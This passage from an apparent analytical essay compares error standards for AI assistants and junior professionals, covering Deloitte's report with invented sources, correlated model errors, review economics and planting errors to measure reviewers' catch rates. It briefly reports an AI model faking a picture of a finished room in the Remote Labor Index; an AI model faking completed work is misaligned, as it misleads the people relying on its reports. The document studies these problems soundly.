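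Acceptance is also a poor measure of quality. A maintainer can reject a sound change that nobody needs, or merge a change with a fault that appears months later. None of these comparisons tracks later faults, so they can't show whether maintainers are too strict or too lenient with agents.

### Deloitte's invented sources

Consulting firms sell reports, which are much harder to test than code. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its compliance rules for welfare recipients. After the department published the report in 2025, the Sydney University researcher Chris Rudge noticed that some of its sources did not exist.

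Letters and emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that the report cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote, one of them on five different pages. The report also gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and cited it to support a point about software design, although the article is about the conditions attached to welfare. Fortune (2025) adds that the report contained an invented quote from a court judgment.

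The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte later acknowledged that it had also used AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. It had not followed its own policy on telling clients about such use. The department demanded back the last instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000.

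Looking up every source before release would have exposed the nonexistent books attributed to Crawford, whether a junior or an AI had invented them. A partner who read the report only for its argument could easily have missed them, because the titles were plausible and Crawford is a real expert in the field. That partner would be trusting that whoever wrote the footnote had seen the book, which is usually safe with a junior, who might get a page number wrong but would rarely make up a book.

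Deloitte described the AI's tasks as formatting, which firms tend to check lightly because people seldom do much damage while formatting. But an AI that completes a half-finished citation can change what the report presents as evidence. If it does so after the partner's last reading, no senior person sees the change. A firm that gives an AI assistant a junior's task and checks the work only as closely as it would check a junior's can therefore be too lenient without intending to be.

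As with a misread court case, somebody had to read Carney's article, not just look it up, to see that it did not support the point.

Deloitte carried out a full review under its Chief Risk Officer only after the errors had become public. It corrected the references and the court summary, and said that its findings and recommendations stood.

In its letter, the department gave the undisclosed use of AI, as well as the errors, as a reason for the repayment. It also complained that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations without mentioning that AI was the cause. A client might have been equally angry if a junior had invented a book, but is unlikely to have expected advance notice that a junior was preparing the footnotes.

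### A junior whose mistake came from an AI tool

If a junior consultant had used an AI tool to complete those citations without checking them, her manager might blame her less because the tool invented the books, or more because she had used it and trusted it. Experiments have mostly tested the simpler question of how people judge a colleague for using AI when nothing has gone wrong.

In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers scored 20 real profiles of other workers, each showing how accurate the person had been in a first job and how much they had relied on AI. The scorers earned money for predicting who would get the most answers right in a second job. They marked people down for relying on AI, even though they had recently been through such an evaluation themselves. The penalty may be partly sensible, because someone who reached the same accuracy with less help may be the better worker.

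*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) reports that some participants gave up part of their own resources to punish AI users. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), cited in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), also report a social penalty for using AI.

If this penalty extends to mistakes, the junior consultant would be blamed both for the invented books and for having used the tool. The experiment with the AI employee ALEX-3 gives some reason to expect the opposite, since some managers in it shifted part of the blame to the software. But those managers were judging their own responsibility, and people may be more willing to blame software for their own oversights than for a subordinate's. The firm's policy probably matters too. A manager at a company where AI writes most of the code can hardly fault a junior for using it, though he can still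 expect her to have checked the result.

A firm could test whether using a tool changes how managers judge a junior's errors by showing them the same faulty report with different accounts of how it was written. In one version the junior worked alone, in another she used a tool the firm had told her to use, and in a third she used one it had not approved. If managers judged the junior who used the firm's tool more harshly than the one who worked alone, they would be penalising her for following instructions.

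Juniors respond to the penalty before they make any mistake. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers relied less on AI because they expected the HR manager evaluating them to score them lower for relying on it. A junior who still wants the help can use AI without disclosing it. A rule like the one reported at Amazon would then miss the AI-assisted changes it was meant to cover, because it depends on juniors admitting that they used AI. Requiring two reviews for every change to a critical system would not depend on disclosure.

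## Arguments for and against a single standard

A rule that requires two reviews for every change to a critical system ignores who wrote the change. One can argue that every error standard should work this way:

1. A client who relies on a wrong memo suffers the same loss whoever wrote it.
2. An error standard exists to limit that loss.
3. So the standard should not depend on who wrote the memo.

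*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* defends a similar principle for explanations, that the openness we demand should depend on the stakes and not on who or what decides. It recommends regular checks of the decision-maker's performance when the stakes are high, while proof of suitable qualifications may be enough when they are low. By this principle, a law firm has a double standard if it demands test results from an AI assistant but trusts an associate because of her law degree, unless it gives the assistant riskier work.

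The first premise is hard to deny for a single memo, but it leaves out how errors are distributed across many memos. The second is weaker, because firms also use their error standards to train people and keep them careful.

### Training and blame

A firm that tolerates an associate's mistakes is partly training a better lawyer. If two years of corrections cut her serious errors from 10% of memos to 4%, the firm avoids serious errors in six of every 100 later memos. Correcting an AI draft does much less to prevent later errors. Several of the law professors whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed also worried that students who rely on AI would never learn to deal with clients or think on their feet. An office that uses software for all its first drafts could therefore have worse lawyers in ten years, even if it makes fewer errors this year.

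The best reply to the argument from training is that it justifies accepting more errors in an associate's drafts and spending more time on them, because she learns from the errors her partner catches. It doesn't justify sending more errors to clients, who gain nothing from them. This reply works well for memos but less well for a resident on her first night shift, who can't learn to work alone without doing it. Some patients will bear a slightly higher risk so that later patients have experienced doctors. An AI system that is no better after its thousandth scan doesn't provide that benefit.

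Another possible reason to be stricter with AI is that software can't be penalized for its mistakes, whereas an associate who misses a deadline may lose her job. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* replies that penalties exist because people are tempted to behave badly. A machine without such temptations doesn't need penalties, which only bring people up to the machine's level.

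This reply is half right. If fear of blame makes the associate careful, her error rate already reflects it. Suppose she makes serious errors in 10% of memos despite that fear, and the AI assistant makes them in 4% without it. Marking the assistant down for its lack of fear would count the effect of fear twice. But an AI system can cut corners without feeling tempted. The model that faked a picture of a finished room in the Remote Labor Index did what penalties discourage people from doing, and the threat of being fired could not have deterred it.

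Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that people have a default reason to hold algorithms to a higher standard than other people. They can redesign an algorithm far more easily than they can rewire a brain, so they are more responsible for an algorithm's decisions than for another person's. This argument applies better to the AI assistant's supplier than to the partner. She chose the assistant but can't redesign it, and she probably has more influence over an associate she trains every day.

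### One fault in a thousand memos

Suppose a firm sends out 1,000 memos a year, and each has a 4% chance of containing a serious error. The firm should expect 40 errors whoever writes the memos. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 6, so in most years there will be between 28 and 52 errors.

Now suppose that one AI assistant writes all the memos. Each year it has a 4% chance of a fault that makes every memo wrong, and it makes no other errors. The expected number of errors is still 40 a year, but the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.04 × 0.96), or about 196. On average, 24 years out of 25 have no errors, and in the other year all 1,000 clients get a wrong answer.

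Real cases lie in between. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a general formula for the variance of an average of N results:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of a single result, which is 0.04 × 0.96 for one memo, and ρ is the average correlation between two results. The formula's first part shrinks as the number of memos grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues apply the formula to financial trades, and it works equally well for errors in memos.

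| Correlation between errors | Expected errors in 1,000 memos | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 62 |
| 1 | 40 | 196 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which a firm would struggle to detect, more than triples the standard deviation.

Each client has a 4% chance of a wrong memo in every row of the table, but the differences between rows matter to the firm, its insurer and the public. Independent errors are very unlikely to ruin a firm with insurance for 100 claims a year, while in the last row the same firm has a 4% chance of ruin.

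All-or-nothing faults are probably rare in language models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), on errors by doctors and by AI, cites research in which repeated runs on the same input gave inconsistent answers. A model may therefore get the limitation period wrong in one memo and right in the next. But its errors also cluster on certain inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on maths problems that differed only in details such as the numbers, and a small set of inputs caused most of the failures. In a law firm, the most likely shared fault is one that affects a particular kind of question. For example, if 40 of the 1,000 memos concern sales of goods, the AI assistant might get all 40 wrong and the other 960 right.

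Buying a second AI tool from another company may not help much, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions.

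Shared errors also make AI a worse reviewer of AI. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) raises this worry about an investment system in which 21 AI agents propose portfolios and review one another's work. If all the agents run on the same model, they could agree because they share the same errors, and the system could be making a single bet without anyone noticing.

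However, these studies don't show that AI errors are more correlated than juniors' errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models. Kim and colleagues' baseline of a third is right only if all wrong answers are equally tempting, which they rarely are. Law graduates who sat the same test would also agree on the popular wrong answers. Associates who learned from the same partner or copy the same template share faults too. A study comparing the two groups would have to give them the same questions and measure how often errors coincide within each group.

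*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* has a good reply to the worry that AI can affect many people at once. People can too, as supreme court judges do, and a decision with wider effects has higher stakes whoever makes it. An associate who writes the template for 1,000 contracts should get more scrutiny than one who drafts a single contract, and so should an AI assistant that drafts all 1,000. This is consistent with the principle that the standard shouldn't depend on who did the work. In practice, AI will still often get more scrutiny, because few associates work at that scale.

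Shared faults also have advantages. If the AI assistant gets all 40 memos on sales of goods wrong, a partner who thoroughly checks 50 of the 1,000 at random has about an 88% chance of seeing at least one of them. She can then look up the other 39. If associates had made 40 unrelated mistakes instead, she would have the same chance of finding one, but it wouldn't help her find the others. And if the assistant gets the four-year rule right, it may get it right for everyone. In the simulated markets of Ross and colleagues, AI traders with accurate information kept prices closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. But when all the traders in an all-AI market read the same misleading commentary, the market's errors were five to seven times the baseline.

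### Fluent prose and new versions

The lawyers whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed found misleading summaries harder to spot than fake citations. One had asked an AI tool when a judge can order a mistrial because of something that happened after the trial. The tool cited a real case whose first trial had ended in a mistrial, but the decision was about a later trial, and the mistrial wasn't at issue. A reader skimming the answer could have missed the error, because the case was real and mentioned a mistrial.

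People can also give polished reasons for bad conclusions, often without realising it. But a partner can question an associate and notice when she is unsure, so these errors are probably harder to detect in an AI's work. A better argument for a single standard is that hidden errors call for closer reading, or for drafts that quote the passage behind each claim, but don't justify changing how many errors a client should have to accept.

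A supplier can also replace the model overnight. Hill argues for stricter treatment partly because AI systems change quickly, although he allows that the difference might disappear if there were one kind of AI that changed as slowly as people do and had been observed for a long time. Replacing the model can make a track record much less informative. After 300 memos in a row without a serious error, a firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the supplier replaced the model 50 memos ago and the older record no longer counts, the firm can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 6%.

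The firm can give the new version the same 300 questions that evening, though somebody still has to mark the answers. It can also ask the supplier to keep the old version available until the new one has passed. It lacks this option with people. First-year associates are a new group every autumn, and firms don't have them redo the previous year's memos.

### The case for a looser standard

One argument for accepting more errors from AI is that another draft costs almost nothing. Suppose an AI assistant gives the wrong limitation period 4% of the time, and the firm asks it three times and takes the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong at most about 0.5% of the time. Repeated attempts could therefore make the assistant more reliable than an associate, even if it is less reliable on a single attempt.

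The trouble is that the errors are unlikely to be independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a formula for this. If p is the error rate of one draft, ρ the correlation between drafts and P the majority's error rate with independent drafts, then the majority's actual error rate is at most

(1 − ρ)P + ρp

With a correlation of 0.5, three drafts reduce the error rate only from 4% to about 2.2%. The paper is far too optimistic in stating that 11 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, could reach 3.4 errors per million even with a correlation of about 0.99. At that correlation, its formula gives an error rate of nearly 5%, hardly better than a single agent. Even if the errors were fully independent, a majority of the 11 agents would be wrong about 5.8 times in a million, which is still above the target. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* also found that repeated sampling filters out random failures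 but leaves the systematic ones, so asking again helps with careless errors but not with a mistaken belief about the law of sales.

Speed is a stronger argument where the alternative is no work at all. Cheong and colleagues report that some public defenders in Louisiana have as many as 1,000 clients, which leaves a few hours for each, and that some cases now involve twelve streams of footage instead of one dashboard video. For lawyers this busy, even a tool that misses some of the evidence can be an improvement. But that doesn't require a looser standard for AI, because the same reasoning would let an inexperienced student watch the video if nobody better was available. Accepting poor work as better than nothing also carries a risk for clients, because the office may then find it harder to get money for more lawyers.

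Rejecting an AI draft also harms no one, whereas an associate whose memo is rejected may lose confidence or a promotion. A firm can therefore tolerate an assistant whose drafts are often useless, as long as the partner can quickly tell which ones are. If she can't, she will spend time reading bad drafts and accept some of them. The same argument can also support a stricter standard for AI, because if rejecting its work is harmless, the partner can set a very high bar for accepting it.

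*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* opposes double standards but accepts that a stricter standard for AI would probably be right if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. The paper argues that there is little reason besides efficiency to adopt a tool that is no better than a person, though efficiency can be a very good reason, as the public defenders' caseloads show. If an AI assistant could reliably limit serious errors to 1% of memos, a client might ask why the firm still lets associates work at 10%, so the argument for a stricter standard applies to people as well.

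### Limits on finished work and rules for checking

People debating a single standard often confuse the limit on errors in work that reaches the client with the requirement for how closely somebody must check a draft. The share of memos that reach clients with a serious error is the drafter's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the reviewer misses, so drafters with different error rates can need very different amounts of checking to meet the same limit.

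Suppose a firm allows serious errors in at most 2 of every 100 memos it sends out. In the earlier example, the partner found 8 of the 10 errors in 100 associate memos but only 1 of the 4 in 100 AI memos. Suppose she now reads both equally carefully and still finds the same shares, because the AI assistant's errors are harder to see. One reading is enough for the associate's memos, since it leaves 2 errors. If each reading of the AI memos finds a quarter of the remaining errors, the number falls from 4 to 3, then to 2.25, then to about 1.7, so she has to read them three times even though they had fewer errors to begin with. In practice, she would probably need more readings or a different reader, because she would tend to overlook the same things each time.

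Experiments on people who work with AI give another reason to set the error limit on finished work and not on the tool, because a tool's accuracy can be a poor guide to the decisions people make with it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with AI help. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and they spent less time and made fewer clicks. In another study that Buijsman cites, participants trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% of the time with an AI that was right 86% of the time, mostly because they kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

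An AI assistant that makes only 2 errors per 100 memos would meet the firm's limit without any checking. But lawyers' professional duties don't allow them to skip checking, and without it the firm wouldn't notice if a new version made 10 errors per 100.

Separating the two standards resolves much of the disagreement. People who want the same standard for AI and people who want AI checked more closely can both be right, because hidden errors and new model versions are reasons to check AI more even when the limit on errors is the same. The argument about the value of training mostly fits too, since it explains why a partner might accept a worse draft from an associate than from an AI while sending the client equally good work in both cases.

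A single standard doesn't settle what the limit should be or whether an average is enough. For a firm that writes 1,000 memos a year, an average error rate of 2% allows 2 errors in every 100 memos, but it also allows 1,000 errors in one year and none in the next 49. A firm worried that one fault could cause errors in many memos therefore needs a second limit, such as a rule that no undetected fault may reach more than 20 clients. To enforce that rule, the firm would have to sample the AI assistant's work on each common kind of question and hold back large batches until somebody had checked a few memos from each.

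Clients may also care about more than the financial loss. Some of the women Viberg Johansson and colleagues interviewed were more forgiving of radiologists and said they would feel cheated if an AI missed a cancer. If this feeling counts as part of the harm, the first premise is false, because the same missed cancer does more harm when a machine missed it. One answer is that the feeling rests on a false belief that the technology doesn't make mistakes, so hospitals should correct the belief instead of setting a stricter limit. But some patients who know the error rates may still want a person to answer for the result, which a lower error rate wouldn't give them.

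### Explanations from people and from machines

A client may also want to know why he got a particular answer. Philosophers have debated whether it is fair to demand more explanation from machines than from people, and much of that debate depends on what an explanation is for.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* argues that AI systems should be allowed to explain their decisions with the kind of reasons that people give. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways to explain behaviour. The physical stance describes matter, the design stance describes how parts work together, and the intentional stance describes beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on a Saturday night, the useful explanation is that she wants to save money for a house, and it doesn't require a brain scan. The paper argues that people never give design explanations for their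 own decisions, and that the reasons they do give may not be the real ones. By contrast, a committee of Britain's House of Lords concluded in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Under the paper's proposal, an insurer's software could tell a driver that she would have got the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

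Günther and Kasirzadeh reply with the example of a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. In the language of beliefs, the plane's stability software thought the nose was too high and decided to push it down. That is accurate but useless to an engineer, who needs the design explanation that the software relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design explanations can matter for people too, as when a neurological disorder makes a patient swear at strangers. But engineers can usually inspect software, while scientists often can't trace a person's decision to the brain's wiring.

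Their other argument is that some systems have no reasons that people could understand. An image classifier might recognise dogs by an arithmetical combination of pixel colours that matches no human idea. Software that translates this into ordinary language might produce a readable but inaccurate explanation of what the classifier did.

Later replies separate the cause of a decision from its justification. Zerilli argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that an explanation in terms of reasons can often be enough to assess whether a decision is justified, even if it doesn't faithfully describe the system's logic. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) goes further and argues that people can trust a model they can justify even if they can't explain it.

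A single standard works well for a memo on a limitation period, because the partner can look up the statute to check whether the client has four years or six to bring a claim. How a person or an AI reached the answer does not affect whether it is right. A single standard works less well for a mammogram, because a plausible sentence about a shadow may be much harder to check than the memo's answer.

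Buijsman thinks only the final decision needs explaining, so a person may use an opaque system as long as she can explain the decision without it. He would avoid uses of AI that leave people merely checking its output, which is all the partner would be doing with the AI memo. But she also mostly checks when an associate writes the memo, and few people think that makes her decision illegitimate. If the objection applies only to AI, it needs a further reason, such as the associate's ability to defend her work when the partner questions it.

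Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument is strongest after an error has occurred. The partner can learn from a justification that the six-year memo is mistaken, but not how many other clients received the same mistake. To estimate that, she needs to know whether the cause was an outdated database, an instruction from the supplier or chance. If the supplier can't tell her, she can ask the AI assistant the same question in fifty different wordings and see where it fails, whereas an associate would notice the repetition by the third.

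## How mismatched standards make delegation unsafe

Even a firm with one limit on escaped errors has to decide how much checking each producer's work needs. Let p be the chance that a memo contains a serious error, d the reviewer's catch rate, L the loss from an error that escapes, and k the cost of reviewing one memo. The share of memos that go out with an error is then p(1 − d). A review catches an error in a share pd of memos and avoids the loss L each time, so on average it pays when

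pdL > k

This leaves out the cost of correcting the error, which is usually small next to L.

As in an earlier example, the associate makes serious errors in 10% of memos and the partner catches 80% of them, while the AI assistant makes them in 4% and she catches 50%. In both cases, 2% of memos go out with serious errors. But if each review costs $50, reviewing an associate's memo pays for itself when an escaped error costs more than $625, while reviewing an AI memo does so only when an escaped error costs more than $2,500.

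If an escaped error costs $1,000, a firm minimising its costs would therefore check its associates' memos and leave the AI assistant's unchecked. An associate's memo would cost the firm $50 for review and $20 in expected losses, while an AI memo would cost only $40 in expected losses. Clients would then get wrong answers in 4% of AI memos, twice the rate for associates, even though nobody had trusted the software too much. Whether this policy is sensible depends on whether the $1,000 includes clients' losses.

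More errors also escape as volume grows. If the firm produces 100 associate memos and 1,000 AI memos a year, 2 errors escape in the associates' memos and 20 in the assistant's. To get the AI total down to 2, the partner would have to catch 95% of the assistant's errors. She is more likely to catch a smaller share, because the same number of partners must review many more memos. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, and that firms will respond by using unverified work instead of slowing down. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how overloaded reviewers might keep approving work at the usual pace by approving it in batches or relying on the submitter's reputation. Both arguments are theoretical rather than based on measurements.

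| | Error rate | Catch rate | Memos that go out wrong | Review pays if L is above | Escaped errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associates, 100 memos | 10% | 80% | 2% | $625 | 2 |
| AI assistant, 1,000 memos | 4% | 50% | 2% | $2,500 | 20 |
| AI assistant, looser checking | 4% | 25% | 3% | $5,000 | 30 |
| AI assistant, checked as well as associates | 4% | 80% | 0.8% | $1,563 | 8 |

### Too loose and too strict

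If the partner gets used to clean AI drafts and her catch rate on them falls to 25%, then 30 errors would escape each year instead of 20. But the AI assistant would seem to have improved in the firm's records, because she would find 10 errors instead of 20.

Faster reading also saves money at first. If a skim costs $20 instead of $50, the firm saves $30,000 a year on 1,000 reads but lets 10 more errors through, so it loses money overall if each escaped error costs more than $3,000. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calls this threshold the break-even defect cost and uses it to judge claims that AI saves time.

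A catch rate of 25% is plausible. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) puts the physicians' catch rate at about a quarter to a third. All the drafts came from AI, so the study can't show whether physicians would have caught more errors in a resident's replies.

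A firm can also be too strict. Suppose the partner could catch 80% of the errors in both kinds of memo, perhaps because the AI assistant quotes the statute behind each claim. If the firm refused to use the assistant and had associates write all 1,000 memos, the partner would miss 20 errors a year, compared with 8 if the assistant wrote them. The firm would probably regard the refusal as caution, since nobody would trace the 12 extra errors back to it. But at the original catch rates, refusing the assistant wouldn't affect accuracy, because 2% of memos go out wrong either way. The firm needs to know its catch rates to tell which situation it is in.

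Trusting AI too much generally wastes more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's model, a reviewer decides how long to look for an error, and the chance of missing it falls exponentially with time. In the main example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if the reviewer misses it. If the AI errs often enough to need checking, a reviewer who thinks it ten times as reliable as it is can save about 12 minutes per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall, once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who thinks it ten times less reliable than it is loses only 7 minutes.

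In the model, a low catch rate also does not necessarily mean that errors are harder to see. If two producers' errors are equally costly and equally easy to find, a reviewer who knows both error rates should let through the same number of wrong memos per hundred from each. If that number is two, she will catch 80% of the associate's errors and 50% of the AI assistant's, as in the worked case, while spending less than half as long on the AI memos. A firm that finds a lower catch rate on AI work should therefore check how long reviewers spent before concluding that the errors are harder to see. If AI errors do take twice as long to find, the number worth letting through doubles.

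Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that could check nine figures in each brief against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of what it actually was, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Lijo also told the reviewer the costs of checking and of errors, which human reviewers rarely know, so the result may not apply to people.

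### Checking too little without bias

A partner usually loses less from a missed error than the firm and its clients do together. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model this conflict of interest in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker can do a task herself or hand it to AI, in which case she chooses how hard to check the result. She gains if the task succeeds, loses if it fails, and bears the burden of her effort. The institution has more at stake in the result and bears only part of that burden.

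In the paper's illustrative case, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Suppose doing a task takes her one unit of effort, as does the most thorough check. If her checking ability is just below a certain level, she does every task herself, but if it is just above, she hands every task to the AI and catches about 35% of its errors. She delegates all the tasks or none because, for a given amount of checking, each delegated task brings her the same gain or loss.

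Calculated from the paper's figures, her own work is worth 7.2 to the institution, and delegated work with the checking she chooses is worth 7.0. If she checked as hard as she could, delegated work would be worth 7.4, so the institution would like her to use the AI and check more. She stops at about three-quarters of the maximum effort because she has roughly half as much at stake as the institution and all the effort of checking falls on her. She knows exactly how reliable the AI is, so her choice involves no automation bias.

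A better AI can lead to worse results. If its success rate on a task rises from 65% to 70%, some workers who are bad at checking its output will stop doing the task themselves and hand it over unchecked, even though their own success rate is 75%.

The model makes the strong assumption that a single worker does one kind of task and knows how reliable the AI is. It also assumes that more effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. When she catches an error, she redoes the task with her usual chance of success, and she never overrules a correct answer. The institution sees results but not how she worked, and nobody gains or loses skill over time. Huang and his co-authors relax several of these assumptions and find much the same pattern. If the worker overestimates the AI, she over-delegates even more often. If heavy delegation has an extra drawback, the sudden switch becomes gradual.

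They also show how to fit the model to data, using 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. The clinician matched the experts on 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when working with AI, while the AI alone matched them on 36.8%. The clinician's drop amounts to two cases, and the researchers had already removed cases in which the clinician seemed to overrule a correct AI answer. They present this as an illustration, not as a test of the model.

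### When a second review adds nothing

Adding a second check on an AI assistant's work can let more errors through, because each reviewer may work less hard knowing the other is there. If two partners independently catch half of the assistant's errors each, only 1% of its memos go out wrong. But *Delegation and Verification under AI* shows that, with a common formula for detection, splitting the same effort equally over several rounds catches no more errors than one round. Two partners who each put in half the effort catch about 29% of the errors each, and 50% together. If each slackens further and catches only 25%, they catch 44% together, and 2.25% of memos go out wrong, compared with 2% when a single partner, knowing that nobody will check after her, catches half the errors.

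Escalation can fail in the same way. An associate who checks an AI memo may read it quickly because a partner will see it next, while the partner may assume the associate looked up the statute. In the org-chart experiment, managers often asked for further review, but further review protects clients only if the next reviewer redoes some of the work.

Extra reviewers help most when they miss different things. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a person using all the systems might have to sift through many useless comments. Models tend to make the same errors, which limits how much a second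 one can add. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reviews of different companies' models matched only 56.7% of the planted errors.

Having an AI check its own work seems to help even less. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) had AI tools reread and correct their own answers about financial documents. Accuracy rose in 4 cases and fell in 11 compared with a plain instruction to do the task, though the difference could be due to chance.

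A firm can make a second review more useful by giving the second reviewer a different task, such as finding the limitation period without seeing the memo's answer. It should also record the errors that only she found. If she has found hardly any after a few hundred memos, her time may be better spent on other work.

### Measuring errors and planting them

To align its standards, a firm needs error rates for associates and for the AI assistant on each kind of task. An overall average can hide a serious weakness. The tools Ahuja tested extracted fixed details from fund documents without error, but got only about 80% of items right when reconciling accounts. One model scored 92.7% across all tasks but only 31.9% on reconciliation.

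*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to compare AI agents with people on the same work. The agents and 54 professionals spent simulated workdays in the same jobs. On average, the agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks, but only 69.7% of those that depended on other people, such as not offering a customer something before a manager had approved it. Where the work called for discretion and fairness, they passed 61.3%. The average agent beat the professionals on everything except discretion, where it did no better. A firm that judged both by one overall error rate might therefore check the agent's technical work too closely and its promises to clients too little. However, the professionals were not specifically juniors, and the study kept only tasks that at least one AI model had failed during development.

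Catch rates are harder to measure because nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed, but the firm can solve this by planting known errors. It needs about 58 planted errors for each producer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 50% catch rate and a 25% one. The AI assistant would have to write about 1,450 memos to make 58 errors naturally, and somebody would still have to find the ones the partner missed.

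*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) suggests two ways to make planted errors. The firm can alter a good AI draft or reuse a real mistake that a reviewer once corrected. Altered drafts are easy to produce but may look unnatural. Past mistakes avoid this problem, but the firm knows only about those that somebody caught, so using them will probably make the catch rate look too high. The catch rate also depends on how subtle the errors are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every AI reviewer found more of the blatant planted errors than of the subtle ones. Similarly, a partner who spots an invented court may still miss a limitation period that is two years too long.

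Planted errors can also give reviewers a reason to keep checking. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's "human-AI contracting paradox", in which motivating people to check costs more as AI becomes more reliable. In the worked case, suppose the firm pays the partner a bonus for every correct AI memo. Her $50 check is worthwhile to her only if the bonus is at least $2,500, and she would collect it on nearly every memo. If the AI assistant's error rate fell to 0.4%, the bonus would have to be $25,000. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on the accuracy of the results has to grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

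Suppose the firm plants an error in 5% of the memos and pays the reviewer $2,000 for each planted error she finds. If she catches half of them, the firm pays an average of $50 per memo, however rarely the AI assistant errs. She can't tell the planted errors from real ones without checking, so she has to look for both.

The proof overstates the problem for lawyers because the model allows bonuses but no penalties, whereas a partner can lose a client or face discipline. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme in simulations that assume reviewers respond to bonuses as the theory predicts. The evidence from people is more indirect. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a new incentive scheme significantly reduced over-reliance on AI among 180 participants, but warns that badly designed incentives can make decisions worse. A firm that plants errors in real memos also has to pay someone to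 remove any that its partners miss.

### One limit on escaped errors

Once the firm knows its catch rates, it can calculate the highest drafter error rate that keeps it within its limit. If at most 2% of memos may go out wrong, the drafter's error rate can be no higher than 2% divided by the share of errors the reviewer misses. The maximum is 10% when she catches 80% of errors, 4% when she catches half, and 2.7% when she catches a quarter.

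Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, made a similar calculation for nurses who use AI advice. The AI would have to be right at least 89% of the time to keep final errors below 10% when novices handle complex tasks. The figure is only illustrative, because Tajima estimated how much people rely on AI from experiments in which members of the public predicted the outcomes of speed dates.

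Ahuja measured how much of an AI tool's output people would have to check to keep the remaining errors below 1%. With a plain tool they had to check everything, because nothing indicated which answers were doubtful. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they had to check only the least confident 49%, and errors stayed below 1% in 17 of 20 tests. When the tool also rechecked its own work, the share fell to 44%, but the tool took more than twice as long as the plain version, and errors stayed below 1% in 16 tests. Ahuja describes the self-checking version as the only one to break the limit, but its 16 successful tests are hardly different from the other version's 17.

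US food assistance already has a limit on errors in finished work. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated checking applications before payment in the 27 jurisdictions at or above 6%. Having staff check only what AI flagged brought 19 of them below the limit, having staff check the cases that a statistical model rated most risky brought 25 below, and combining the two methods brought 26 below.

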